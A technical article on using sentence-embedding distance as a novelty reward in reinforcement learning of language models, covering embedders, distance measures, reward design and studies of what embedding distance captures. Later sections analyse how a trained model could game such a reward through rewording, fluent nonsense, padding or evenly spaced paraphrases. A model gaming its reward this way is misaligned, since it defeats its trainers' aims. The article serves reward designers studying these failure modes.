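# Embedding-distance novelty rewards for language model generations

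## How a sentence embedding becomes a novelty reward

An embedding-distance novelty reward is a part of a language model's training score that rises as the model's response gets farther from other responses. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses, receives a score for each one, and becomes more likely to produce the responses that scored well. The score usually reflects only quality, and the novelty reward adds an incentive for variety. Distance is measured between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole text, built so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. A separate model, the embedder, computes these lists and usually stays frozen while the language model learns.

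Researchers want to reward novelty because language models often give nearly the same answer each time someone asks an open question after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes, and the researchers computed how widely the labels spread. Before post-training, larger models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after it they wrote less varied ones. Asking for several varied stories at once helped but did not close the gap. However, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*,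 report that their results on preference tuning, a common late stage of post-training, differ from an earlier study that found a substantial loss of diversity. They suspect that the choice of tasks explains the difference.

Springer and colleagues' own remedy starts with the pretraining data. A novelty reward is applied later and needs only a numerical measure of how different two texts are, one fast enough to compute at every training step.

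### From text to vector

An embedder splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies language models. This produces one vector per token, which also depends on other tokens in the text. A 40-token answer yields 40 vectors and a 90-token answer yields 90, so the two can't yet be compared directly. Pooling reduces each set to a single vector of fixed length. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), whose code became the widely used Sentence Transformers library, averaged the token vectors by default. Other embedders keep only one token's vector. The bge models use a marker at the start of the text. Qwen3-Embedding uses a marker at the end, because each token in its network is processed using only the tokens before it, so only the last vector can reflect the whole text.

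Pooling alone gives poor results. Reimers and Gurevych averaged the token vectors of BERT, a language model, without further training and compared the resulting similarities with human ratings of sentence pairs. BERT averaged 54.8 across seven datasets, on a scale where 100 means the two rankings agree perfectly. Averaging vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, scored 61.3. BERT's score rose to 74.9 after they trained it on about a million sentence pairs, labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

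Most current embedders learn contrastively, from pairs of texts that belong together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, the paper behind the e5 models, gathered such pairs from the web: a Reddit post and a comment on it, a question and an upvoted answer, a paper's title and its abstract. For each pair (q, p), the passages from all the other pairs in the same training batch serve as dissimilar examples, p₁, p₂ and so on. Training then minimises

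L = −log [ exp(cos(q, p)/τ) / ( exp(cos(q, p)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(cos(q, pⱼ)/τ) ) ]

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, defined in the part on distance below, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the probability of picking q's true partner from the candidates. The loss falls when the true partner moves closer to q and the others move away. With 32,768 pairs in a batch, each text had more than 32,000 wrong partners.

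This kind of training treats texts as similar if they were found together, even if they don't mean the same thing. The model card for *all-mpnet-base-v2*, a popular embedder on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, lists 1.17 billion training pairs, of which 726 million are Reddit comments. A reply that disagrees with a comment is still paired with it as similar. Wang and colleagues partly correct for this in a second training stage, which uses contradictory sentences as dissimilar examples. Even so, training doesn't guarantee that the distance between embeddings reflects a difference in meaning, so this has to be tested by experiment.

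As a last step, most embedders divide the vector by its length, so all embeddings have length 1 and differ only in direction.

Embeddings are useful for training because they make comparing texts fast. A network that takes in two texts at once and outputs their similarity can be more accurate, but it has to run once for every pair. Reimers and Gurevych calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million runs, or 65 hours on one graphics processor. With embeddings, it takes 10,000 runs, one per sentence, which last about five seconds in total, and comparing the embeddings adds a hundredth of a second.

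### The embedders in common use

The usual embedders are general-purpose models, made for jobs such as search and clustering.

| Embedder | Size | Numbers per vector | Input limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 22.7 million parameters | 384 | 256 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 110 million parameters | 768 | 384 |
| bge (English, v1.5) | small, base, large | 384, 768, 1,024 | 512 |
| gte | small, base, large | 384, 768, 1,024 | 512 |
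| e5 (v2) | small, base, large | 384, 768, 1,024 | 512 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters | 1,024, 2,560, 4,096 | about 32,000 |

The figures for bge, gte and e5 come from the model card for *bge-base-en-v1.5* by BAAI, the Beijing research academy that makes the bge models. The Qwen3 figures come from *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The two parameter counts in millions come from a copy of the model card for Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* and from an online model guide by VIPS. Of the two older models, all-mpnet-base-v2 gives better embeddings, but all-MiniLM-L6-v2 runs five times faster, according to Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*.

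Newer embedders score higher on public leaderboards, but those scores average many tasks. A novelty reward depends on an ability much closer to rating how similar two sentences are than to retrieving documents. In BAAI's comparison, bge-base beats all-mpnet-base-v2 by more than nine points at retrieval but by only two at rating sentence similarity.

If a text is longer than the input limit, software that loads these models embeds only the beginning. Sentence Transformers' *Computing Embeddings* puts 512 tokens at 300 to 400 English words, so all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with half that limit, covers perhaps 150 to 200. Two stories with the same opening page and different endings would get identical embeddings and a distance of zero, so a model under training could not earn any novelty reward for a new ending.

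The limit is also easy to get wrong. In *max model size / max seq length*, a Hugging Face user asked which of two conflicting settings applied to all-mpnet-base-v2. Tom Aarsen, who maintains the Sentence Transformers library, answered that the limit was 384 (BAAI's table has 514). In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, another user raised the same problem with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Aarsen explained that its training texts had been shorter than 256 tokens, and that longer inputs gave worse results than the same inputs cut to 256. But the 256-token limit applies only in Sentence Transformers. Anyone who loads the model through the more basic transformers package gets 512, so two teams that both report using "all-MiniLM-L6-v2" may be computing different distances for long responses.

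### Measuring distance

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine similarity. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Some researchers, including Guo and colleagues, halve it to get a scale from 0 to 1.

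The Sentence Transformers documentation gives an example computed with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. "The weather is lovely today." and "It's so sunny outside!" have a similarity of 0.67, so their distance is 0.33, even though they make nearly the same remark about the weather. Both are farther from "He drove to the stadium.", as they should be, at distances between 0.85 and 0.90.

For vectors of length 1, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance carries the same information:

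|u − v|² = |u|² + |v|² − 2(u · v) = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

For embeddings scaled to unit length, the Euclidean distance is the square root of twice the cosine distance. Both rank pairs in the same order, so the choice hardly matters for search. It can matter for a reward, because the square root enlarges small distances relative to large ones. For example, cosine distances of 0.04 and 1.00 differ by a factor of 25, but the corresponding Euclidean distances, 0.28 and 1.41, differ by a factor of 5. A reward based on Euclidean distance therefore gives relatively more credit for small changes, which may only be rewording.

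Embedders also differ in the range of distances they produce. The Hugging Face card for *Multilingual-E5-base* lists similarities bunched between about 0.7 and 1.0, and BAAI gives a range of roughly 0.6 to 1 for the first bge models, a problem that version 1.5 eases. Both cards attribute the bunching to a training temperature of 0.01. At that temperature, a lead of 0.1 in cosine similarity makes the true partner e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as a given wrong one under the loss formula. Once the right text is slightly ahead, training therefore does little to push the wrong ones further away.

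The range of an embedder's distances matters in a reward because training adds the novelty term to a quality score. An embedder whose distances stay below 0.3 contributes far less to the sum than one whose distances reach 0.9. The two cards tell users not to worry about the range, but their advice applies to search, where only the order of the scores matters.

### Four choices

Anyone designing a reward of this type must choose an embedder, which texts to compare a response with, how to reduce the distances to one number, and how to combine that number with the quality score.

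The choice of embedder determines the range of distances and how much of a long response counts. Several embedders also accept an instruction, a short phrase placed before the text. The Sentence Transformers documentation gives "Identify the topic or theme based on the text:" as an example for clustering. In principle, a designer could use such an instruction to make topic affect the distances more than style does.

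The novelty reward measures a response's distance from a collection of texts called the comparison set. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, and the responses it samples for one prompt in one training step are called a group. The most convenient comparison set is the rest of the response's group, because those texts are already available. Other options are everything the policy has produced so far, or a fixed reference set such as human answers or the original model's answers.

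These sets encourage different behaviour. If responses only have to be far from a fixed reference set, the whole group can earn the reward by converging on one new answer. Comparing responses within the group prevents this but ignores earlier steps, so the policy can produce the same four ideas at every step as long as the four differ from each other. Comparing with all earlier outputs discourages this repetition, but the target then keeps changing. Guo and colleagues make a related distinction in measurement between the variety of many answers to one input and the variety of single answers across many inputs. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, and they measure the second.

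Suppose the group has G responses and d(i, j) is the distance between responses i and j. The simplest way to combine the distances is to average them:

nᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) Σ d(i, j), summing over all j other than i

The average of these novelty scores over the group equals the mean pairwise distance, which Guo and colleagues also report as their measure of semantic diversity. Each response's reward is therefore its share of the group's total diversity. A common alternative is the nearest-neighbour distance, which is the distance to the closest other response or closest few. An exact duplicate scores zero under this rule even if it is far from every other response, but it can still score well under the average. Averages have another weakness when the comparison set is a long history. Some designs score the volume that the group's vectors span instead of using individual distances.

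Distance alone would be a poor reward, because a policy could score highly by answering every question with random sentences. Guo and colleagues caution that high semantic diversity can come from noisy or irrelevant content. Designers therefore combine novelty with a quality score, which may come from an answer checker or a reward model (a model trained to score responses). They can add the two, making the reward quality plus λ times novelty, where λ is the weight on novelty. They can also multiply them, so that an answer with a quality score of zero gets no reward, or set a quality gate, which grants the novelty term only to responses that are correct or good enough.

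### A worked example

Many of these systems train with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each prompt the policy samples a group, each response i gets a reward rᵢ, and the method computes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. Only how a response's reward compares with the others in its group matters, so adding the same amount to every reward in the group has no effect.

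Take the prompt "Suggest something to do on a rainy afternoon", and a group of three:

- A: "Read a novel." Vector (1, 0), quality 0.80.
- B: "Curl up with a good book." Vector (0.96, 0.28), quality 0.70.
- C: "Bake some bread." Vector (0, 1), quality 0.60.

These vectors and quality scores are invented, and real embeddings have hundreds of numbers instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same. All three vectors have length 1, so the dot product of any two is their cosine similarity. The similarity is 0.96 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and 0.28 for B and C. Subtracting each from 1 gives distances of 0.04, 1.00 and 0.72.

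Averaging gives A a novelty of (0.04 + 1.00)/2 = 0.52, B (0.04 + 0.72)/2 = 0.38, and C (1.00 + 0.72)/2 = 0.86. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, A and B each get 0.04 and C gets 0.72. The table shows the reward for each answer under five scoring rules, all with weight λ = 1, and gives the advantage in brackets.

| Scoring rule | A (novel) | B (good book) | C (bread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.80 (+1.22) | 0.70 (0.00) | 0.60 (−1.22) |
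| Quality + average distance | 1.32 (+0.21) | 1.08 (−1.32) | 1.46 (+1.10) |
| Quality + nearest-neighbour distance | 0.84 (−0.50) | 0.74 (−0.90) | 1.32 (+1.40) |
| Quality + average distance, gate at quality 0.65 | 1.32 (+1.07) | 1.08 (+0.27) | 0.60 (−1.34) |
| Quality + average distance, all distances at 30% | 0.96 (+1.35) | 0.81 (−1.04) | 0.86 (−0.30) |

When the reward is quality alone, GRPO makes the novel (A) more likely and the bread (C) less likely. Repeated steps like this are one way a model ends up with a single stock answer. Adding the average distance with a large enough weight λ reverses the order, and training then reinforces bread most. C overtakes A only when 0.60 + 0.86λ exceeds 0.80 + 0.52λ, which requires λ above about 0.59.

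The nearest-neighbour rule penalises near-duplicates more heavily than the averaged version does. A is the best of the three answers, yet its probability now falls because B, in the same group, makes the same suggestion. A would have done better in a group without B. The averaged version also treats the two differently despite their shared suggestion, giving A 0.14 more novelty because its vector is further from that of the bread answer.

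C falls below the gate's threshold, so it gets no novelty reward and ends up where it was under quality alone. A and B are still rewarded for their distance from C. A strict gate therefore protects quality but can also deny the novelty reward to the only answer that was different.

The last row imitates an embedder whose similarities are bunched together, like e5. The answers, quality scores and λ are the same as in the second row, but every distance is 30% as large, and the bread answer's advantage is negative again. A λ that works with one embedder may therefore have almost no effect with another.

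When quality scores tie, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies small differences in novelty. Suppose that all three answers to a mathematics problem are correct, each with quality 1, and that their novelty scores are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22, as large as those in the first row of the table, where the quality scores were 0.1 apart. The whole update then depends on differences in distance that may be only noise. Variants of GRPO that leave out the division avoid this amplification.

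## Tests of whether embedding distance follows meaning or wording

People who use embedding distance as a novelty reward assume that texts with more distant embeddings differ more in what they say. Ordinary examples can't show whether this is true, because texts that say different things usually use different words too, so a distance that tracked only wording would look right most of the time. Researchers therefore build test sets in which the wording varies while the content stays the same, or the reverse.

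### Changing wording and content separately

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2021) introduced the method that later studies follow. Researchers already had embedding-based diversity scores, such as the volume that a set of vectors fills, but no agreed way to find out what affected those scores. Guo and colleagues credit Tevet and Berant with the first systematic evaluation. Their method is to produce many sets of texts while varying one setting that should affect diversity, and then to calculate how closely a measure's scores follow that setting. Tevet and Berant report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the scores and the setting rank the sets in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

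They also showed how to turn any measure of similarity between two sentences into a measure of diversity for a whole set S:

D(S) = −(average of sim(i, j) over all pairs of sentences in S)

D ranks sets in the same order as mean pairwise distance does when sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. It measures lexical diversity when sim counts the n-grams (runs of consecutive words) that two sentences share.

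The first test varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often a language model picks less likely words. Sampling temperature is unrelated to the temperature used in training embedders. Models wrote sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2, on three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing three words from a film script. At a temperature of 0.25, most of the endings to a story about a fire next door read "It was a fire." At 1.1, they included "It turned out to be a mechanic."

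In the second test, each crowd worker wrote five responses to a prompt, as different in content and structure as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times. Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies in content. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a set with varied content contains "Pretty much everything." and "Nothing, really.", while a set that repeats one message contains "Not much." and "It was pretty dull." The table gives the correlations for an n-gram measure, the embedding distance (from an early Sentence-BERT model) and human ratings of each set's diversity.

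| Measure | Temperature: stories | Temperature: replies | Temperature: film lines | Content: stories | Content: replies | Content: film lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct n-grams | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Embedding distance | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The n-gram measure followed temperature more closely than either the embedding distance or the human raters did. Tevet and Berant read its advantage over the raters as a hint that temperature mostly makes superficial changes to text. On content, the embedding distance was clearly better than the n-gram measure and came close to the raters. The correlations in the two halves of the table can't be compared directly, because the content label has only two values, which caps the correlation at about 0.87. The raters' 0.85 on stories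 is therefore close to the maximum. With the best cut-off, their ratings separated the two kinds of set with 95% accuracy, against 90% for embeddings and 77% for n-grams.

Some of the embeddings' success still came from wording. Tevet and Berant collected 6,000 sets in this way and selected 3,000 of them so that the n-gram measure had no correlation with the content label. The embedding distance's correlations with that label on the three tasks were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.80 for the full collection, and 0.63, 0.53 and 0.73 for the selected half. BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token, fell much further on stories, from 0.60 to 0.35. In a sample from the selected half, human ratings had a correlation about 0.1 higher than the embedding distance on every task.

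The content test is also easy, because a measure only has to distinguish five different ideas from one idea expressed five times, whereas a reward has to handle everything in between. The test also does not cover the opposite case, in which the meaning changes but the wording barely does. Tevet and Berant considered it almost impossible to vary content without varying form.

### Paraphrases, scrambled words and nonsense

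Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, added intermediate levels and deliberately broken text. They used CommonGen, a benchmark that gives a model a few words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple", and asks for a plausible sentence containing all of them. Three language models wrote four sentences for each word list. The researchers then replaced some sentences with paraphrases of others. They also produced sets of fluent sentences that make no sense, sets of sentences with their nouns shuffled, and sets of sentences with all their words shuffled.

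They compared twelve measures. Seven are form-based and count n-grams. One of these is self-BLEU, the average n-gram overlap between the sentences in a set, which is subtracted from 1 so that a higher score means more variety. The other five are content-based and use embeddings from SimCSE, a contrastively trained embedder. These are the mean pairwise distance, the mean nearest-neighbour distance and three versions of the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different items a set contains. Four identical sentences score 1, and four completely unrelated ones score 4.

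GPT-4o supplied the labels used as the correct answers. When the researchers asked it which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second in 87% of cases, even though they had randomized the order. So they had it grade each set separately from 1 to 5, averaged five runs, and dropped pairs whose grades were less than half a point apart. As a check, five trained linguistic annotators judged 70 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time on average. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so the labels contain a fair amount of noise. All 70 pairs consisted of well-formed sentences, so nobody checked GPT-4o's grades for the nonsense.

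On CommonGen, the content-based measures matched GPT-4o's choice of set in 72% to 81% of pairs, depending on the measure and on which model wrote the sentences. The form-based measures matched it in 48% to 74%. Most of that gap comes from the broken text. Mean pairwise distance did between one percentage point worse and eight points better than self-BLEU on well-formed sentences, but 30 to 53 points better on the broken sets. On a second benchmark, where the model explains why a statement is absurd, the two were about equal.

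The average scores for sentences by GPT-4-turbo help to explain this. The table gives the embedding scores as cosine distances.

| Set of four sentences | Wording variety (1 − self-BLEU-3) | Mean pairwise distance | Mean nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 0.795 | 0.268 | 0.201 |
| Three sentences, one with a paraphrase | 0.734 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Two sentences, each with a paraphrase | 0.642 | 0.200 | 0.031 |
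| Two sentences, one with two paraphrases | 0.633 | 0.175 | 0.095 |
| Nouns shuffled | 0.891 | 0.288 | 0.225 |
| All words shuffled | 0.968 | 0.276 | 0.213 |
| Fluent nonsense | 0.810 | 0.420 | 0.352 |

In the third row, the closest neighbour of each sentence should be its own paraphrase, so 0.031 is roughly the distance between two paraphrases. That is less than a sixth of the nearest-neighbour distance in the original sets, which is good evidence that this embedder discounts rewording. The paraphrases were fairly mild, though; one example in the paper pairs "A couple take their dog for a walk in the park every morning." with "Every morning, the couple and their dog take a walk in the park."

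The same repetition lowers the mean pairwise distance only from 0.268 to 0.200, because four of the six pairs in the set still consist of different sentences.

Shuffling every word raises the wording score, which is based on self-BLEU, almost to its maximum and hardly changes either embedding score. Fluent nonsense raises the mean pairwise embedding distance by 57% but barely changes the wording score. Among the broken sets, the wording score is therefore highest for shuffled text, while the embedding scores are highest for fluent nonsense. GPT-4o probably also ranked fluent nonsense above shuffled text, which would explain most of the embeddings' large lead on this material.

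Every pair in the study contained two sets of the same quality, either both well-formed or both broken, so a measure could score broken text above well-formed text without losing accuracy. Both embedding measures did this on average for all three kinds of broken text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody should evaluate diversity without considering quality.

### Detecting more topics

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, take the embeddings as given and ask which way of reducing them to a single score works best. They collected 21 such measures and tested each on three components of diversity. Variety is the number of categories in a collection, balance is how evenly the texts are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. A collection of 50 cake recipes and 50 bread recipes has less disparity than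 one of 50 cake recipes and 50 court rulings, though variety and balance are the same.

The EmbDivBench benchmark changes one component of diversity at a time. Each test is a sequence of five collections of 10,000 items. In the variety test, the number of categories rises from 10 to 50. In the balance test, the collections range from an even spread across categories to one in which a single category holds half the items. In the disparity test, the number of categories stays at 50, and they come from 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 broader areas. One version of the benchmark uses artificial vectors, and the other uses Wikipedia sentences embedded with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with Wikipedia's topics as the categories.

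No measure responded to one component alone. On artificial vectors, six measures had correlations of at least 0.9 with the true order on all three components. On Wikipedia sentences none did, and disparity was the hardest component. Graph entropy had the highest average correlation across the three components on text, at 0.88. Cluster inertia, which adds up squared distances from cluster centres, had 0.85, the mean nearest-neighbour distance 0.82 and the Vendi score 0.77. The mean pairwise distance, the most common choice in the field, had an average correlation on text about half as high as on artificial vectors, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

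Simple arithmetic shows why an average is so insensitive to variety. Suppose a large collection is spread evenly over k topics, two texts on the same topic are a distance w apart, and two texts on different topics are a larger distance b apart. About 1/k of all pairs share a topic, so

mean pairwise distance ≈ b − (b − w)/k

Going from 10 topics to 50 raises the average distance by only 0.08 × (b − w). If b − w is 0.2, the average rises by 0.016, which random differences between topics can easily hide. The nearest-neighbour distance is more sensitive. In a collection of 10,000 sentences, each sentence shares its topic with about 1,000 others when there are 10 topics but only about 200 when there are 50, so its nearest neighbour is usually farther away when there are 50.

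A demonstration of the software that grew out of this work shows the same flattening. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, started with 1,000 lines of news and mixed in scientific abstracts, GitHub text and YouTube text one at a time, keeping the total at 1,000 lines. The mean pairwise distance rose from 0.812 to 0.917 with the second source, to 0.941 with the third and to 0.952 with the fourth. The Vendi score more than doubled over the same steps, from 90 to 203.

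A training group is far smaller than these collections, but the same pattern holds. If eight answers are spread evenly over k ideas, with all same-idea pairs equally close and all other pairs equally far apart, going from one idea to two produces 57% of the largest possible rise in average distance. Going from two to four adds 29%, and from four to eight adds 14%. A reward based on average distance therefore gives a much stronger incentive to find a second idea than an eighth.

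The choice of embedder also changed the results. Mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, reasonable on both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a 7-billion-parameter e5 model. Graph entropy's correlation with disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3. A larger embedder with better leaderboard results is therefore not necessarily better for this purpose. Su and colleagues note that Qwen3 and e5 are designed for retrieval and ranking, and they base their main conclusions on the much smaller MiniLM.

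EmbDivBench equates meaning with topic, so it counts two sentences on the same topic as belonging together even if they make opposite claims. For a reward, this matters more than the noise in the benchmark's topic assignments. An author checked 750 of the Wikipedia sentences and found that 17.9% did not support their assigned topic, though this noise was similar at all five levels.

### Distance without a change in meaning

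Paraphrases can be much farther apart than the 0.031 from CommonGen. The two remarks about sunny weather in the Sentence Transformers documentation share almost no words and are 0.33 apart under all-MiniLM-L6-v2. That is more than the average distance between *different* CommonGen sentences under SimCSE. The comparison is loose because the embedders differ, but it shows that a model may be able to increase distance substantially by rewording the same remark.

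Style also affects embedding distance, to a degree that depends on the embedder. *emb-diversity* compared about 800 essays by people with a similar number by language models on the same topics. Under all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose embedder, the mean pairwise distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the model essays. Under an embedder trained to represent writing style, it was 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the model essays. The language models therefore wrote in a far more uniform style, but the general-purpose distances reflected almost none of this difference. This may be partly because the essays covered many topics, and differences between topics dominate such an average. A designer who wants varied style can't rely on a general-purpose embedder to reward it, so some systems add a second reward from a style embedder.

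When everyone writes to the same brief, general-purpose embedders detect a difference between people and AI, but not consistently. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, had 200 people write short stories and 400 write a sales pitch for a camera, half of them with an AI assistant. They measured how similar the texts were with seven embedders, two of which are meant to capture style, and with four lexical measures. The final texts of people with AI help were significantly more alike in 19 of 28 tests with embedders. In the story task, the lexical measures showed a large difference between the AI's first drafts and the final texts, but almost no difference between the final texts of people with and without AI, where the embedders still showed one.

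Jo and Raghavan also paid half of the participants for originality. Among those who wrote pitches without AI, this significantly increased diversity as measured by three of the seven embedders, but not as measured by the other four on the same texts. A training run that used only one embedder would not have revealed this disagreement. Jo and Raghavan regard embeddings as a mixture of meaning and style, and treat diversity as something no single measure captures.

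There is less evidence on length. The *emb-diversity* team sampled only lines of 201 to 300 characters so that long texts would not distort their comparison. Jo and Raghavan left out story drafts of under 200 words when they tracked diversity over time, because embeddings of short, unfinished texts may be unstable. Neither study measured how far an embedding moves when a text gets longer without adding meaning. This matters in training because a model can pad its answers with irrelevant text.

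Whether a translation counts as new depends on how the embedder was trained. LaBSE, a multilingual embedder, was trained to match sentences with their translations, so the same statement in French and English should get similar vectors. An embedder trained mainly on English lacks this training, so a language model might increase the embedding distance by switching languages. Changing the formatting may also increase it, but none of these experiments tests this, for instance by comparing a paragraph with a bulleted list of the same content.

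### Changes in meaning that leave the embedding nearly in place

The opposite error occurs when a small edit reverses the meaning of a sentence. *Sentence Smith* (2025) generates such edits automatically to test embedders. For example, "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent." and "The snake bites the tiger." describe the same event in different words. Swapping the roles in the second sentence gives "The tiger bites the snake.", which describes a different event but is closer in structure to the first sentence than the unedited version was.

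Negation is the best-studied case. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a statement about polar bear DNA with its negation and a third sentence. A good embedder should place the negation much farther from the statement than the third sentence, but most of the general-purpose embedders tested did not. One example can't establish how common this failure is. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) provides more systematic measurements, although for embedders that match text with sound recordings. In both models it tested, the embeddings reflected which sounds a description mentioned much better than what it said about them. A negated description was slightly closer to its affirmative version than to a paraphrase of itself. In one of the models, WAVE-7B, adding or removing the negation moved the embedding only 12% as far as replacing the sound with another. Two descriptions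 that differed only in which sound was negated had a similarity of 0.90 in WAVE-7B and 0.70 in the other model, CLAP.

*ALEE* (2026) tests embedders in many languages on pairs of sentences that differ by one small edit. Negation was consistently easier to detect than the other three kinds of edit, which were swapped roles, antonyms and replacing a word with a more general one. No embedder was perfect on any of the three datasets. These results are compatible with those of *The Sound of Absence*, which compares negation with a complete change of subject rather than with other small edits. An embedder can reliably place a negated sentence slightly farther away than a faithful version, which is enough to pass a ranking test but would add little to a reward.

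Embedding distance also captures word order poorly. *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (2023) tested five embedders on three datasets by swapping words within sentences and measuring how much the cosine similarity changed. All five struggled to register the new order. This fits the CommonGen scores, where fully shuffled sentences were about as far from each other as intact ones. The paper tested the embedders of 2023, but the *ALEE* results suggest that newer ones still have difficulty with swapped roles.

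Such errors make a novelty reward too small when it should be large. If one answer argues that a city should close a street to cars, and another uses nearly the same words to argue that it should not, the second may receive a smaller novelty reward than a reworded copy of the first. Training on this signal does little to encourage disagreement and more to encourage changes of subject. In mathematics, a correct solution and an incorrect one may differ in a single number. *ALEE*'s four edits do not include changing a number, so they do not directly show how embedders handle that case.

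### From measuring text to rewarding it

All of these studies score texts that were written without regard to the score. Training removes that condition, since the policy now produces whatever text the measure scores highly. A simple model shows what follows. Suppose the measured distance is the sum of a real difference in meaning and an unrelated error, which includes the effects of wording:

d = m + e

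Suppose also that m and e are independent and normally distributed, and that d has a correlation of 0.8 with m on ordinary text. The square of the correlation, 0.64, is the share of the variance in d that comes from m. Texts selected for a distance 1 unit above average will have, on average, 0.64 units more real difference and 0.36 units more error, so even mild selection with a good measure adds substantial error.

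Unlike selection, training changes how the texts are generated, so the policy can produce combinations of m and e that don't occur in ordinary writing. If e is easier to raise than m, most of the gain in distance can come from e, and the original correlation of 0.8 doesn't indicate how large that share can get.

An earlier study by the CommonGen team suggests that when a task leaves little freedom in what to say, a demand for variety mostly changes the wording. In *Improving Diversity of Commonsense Generation by Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 to write several different sentences for each list of words, and compared the results with its default output and with human sentences. On CommonGen, n-gram overlap fell from 77 to 44, which is 63% of the way to the human score of 25. Mean cosine similarity fell from 0.93 to 0.85, only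 31% of the way to the human score of 0.67. On another task, which asks for sentences relating just two concepts, both scores nearly reached the human level or passed it. Zhang and colleagues had warned that a model forced to include every word on a list may make only trivial changes, such as reordering words or changing their endings. The study used prompting rather than training, but the incentive is similar.

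Writing nonsense is another easy way to increase embedding distance. In the 2025 CommonGen scores, a policy that moved from sensible sentences to fluent nonsense would have raised its mean pairwise distance from 0.268 to 0.420. No rearrangement of sensible ideas in that experiment produced a comparable gain. A quality score must offset this incentive at every step of training, including on outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data.

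A measure that does very well on a benchmark can also be useless as a reward. Graph entropy had the best overall result in EmbDivBench. It divides each text's distances by their sum and measures how evenly the resulting shares are spread, so halving every distance doesn't change the score. Four paraphrases that are all 0.03 apart score the same as four different answers that are all 0.30 apart. This never matters in collections of Wikipedia sentences, because they always contain a wide range of distances. But a policy rewarded for graph entropy could collapse to a single idea without losing any reward, as long as it spaced its rewordings evenly.

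For the same reason, a rising diversity score is weak evidence of success when the same embedder computed both the score and the reward. Evaluating with a second embedder helps only if the two have different weaknesses, and most of the models tested on negation and word order had similar ones. Human ratings are a more independent check. So is a classifier trained to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, though a policy can learn to exploit the classifier too if it is used as the reward.

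## Average distance from all earlier outputs against nearest-neighbour distance

When the reward compares each new output with everything the policy has written so far, the comparison set can hold hundreds of thousands of texts by the end of training. How strongly the reward penalises repetition then depends on how it combines the distances into one number. An early embedding-based novelty reward averaged them, which barely penalises repetition when the history is long.

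### A reward for distance from the whole history

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a model with 137 million parameters, to write test prompts for another language model. The main score came from a classifier that judged the other model's response. Training on that score alone tended to produce the same few successful prompts over and over, so they added a reward for low similarity to earlier outputs:

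B(x) = −(1/|X|) Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)), summing over all x′ in X

Here φ(x) is the embedding of output x, X is the collection of texts the policy has generated so far, and |X| is the number of texts in it. B equals the average cosine distance minus one, so the two rank outputs identically. Hong and colleagues print a sum, without dividing by |X|. But they also describe the term as bounded, which a sum over a growing history would not be, and later work treats it as an average. They cite Sentence-BERT without naming the embedder they used. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that kept most of their settings, used all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

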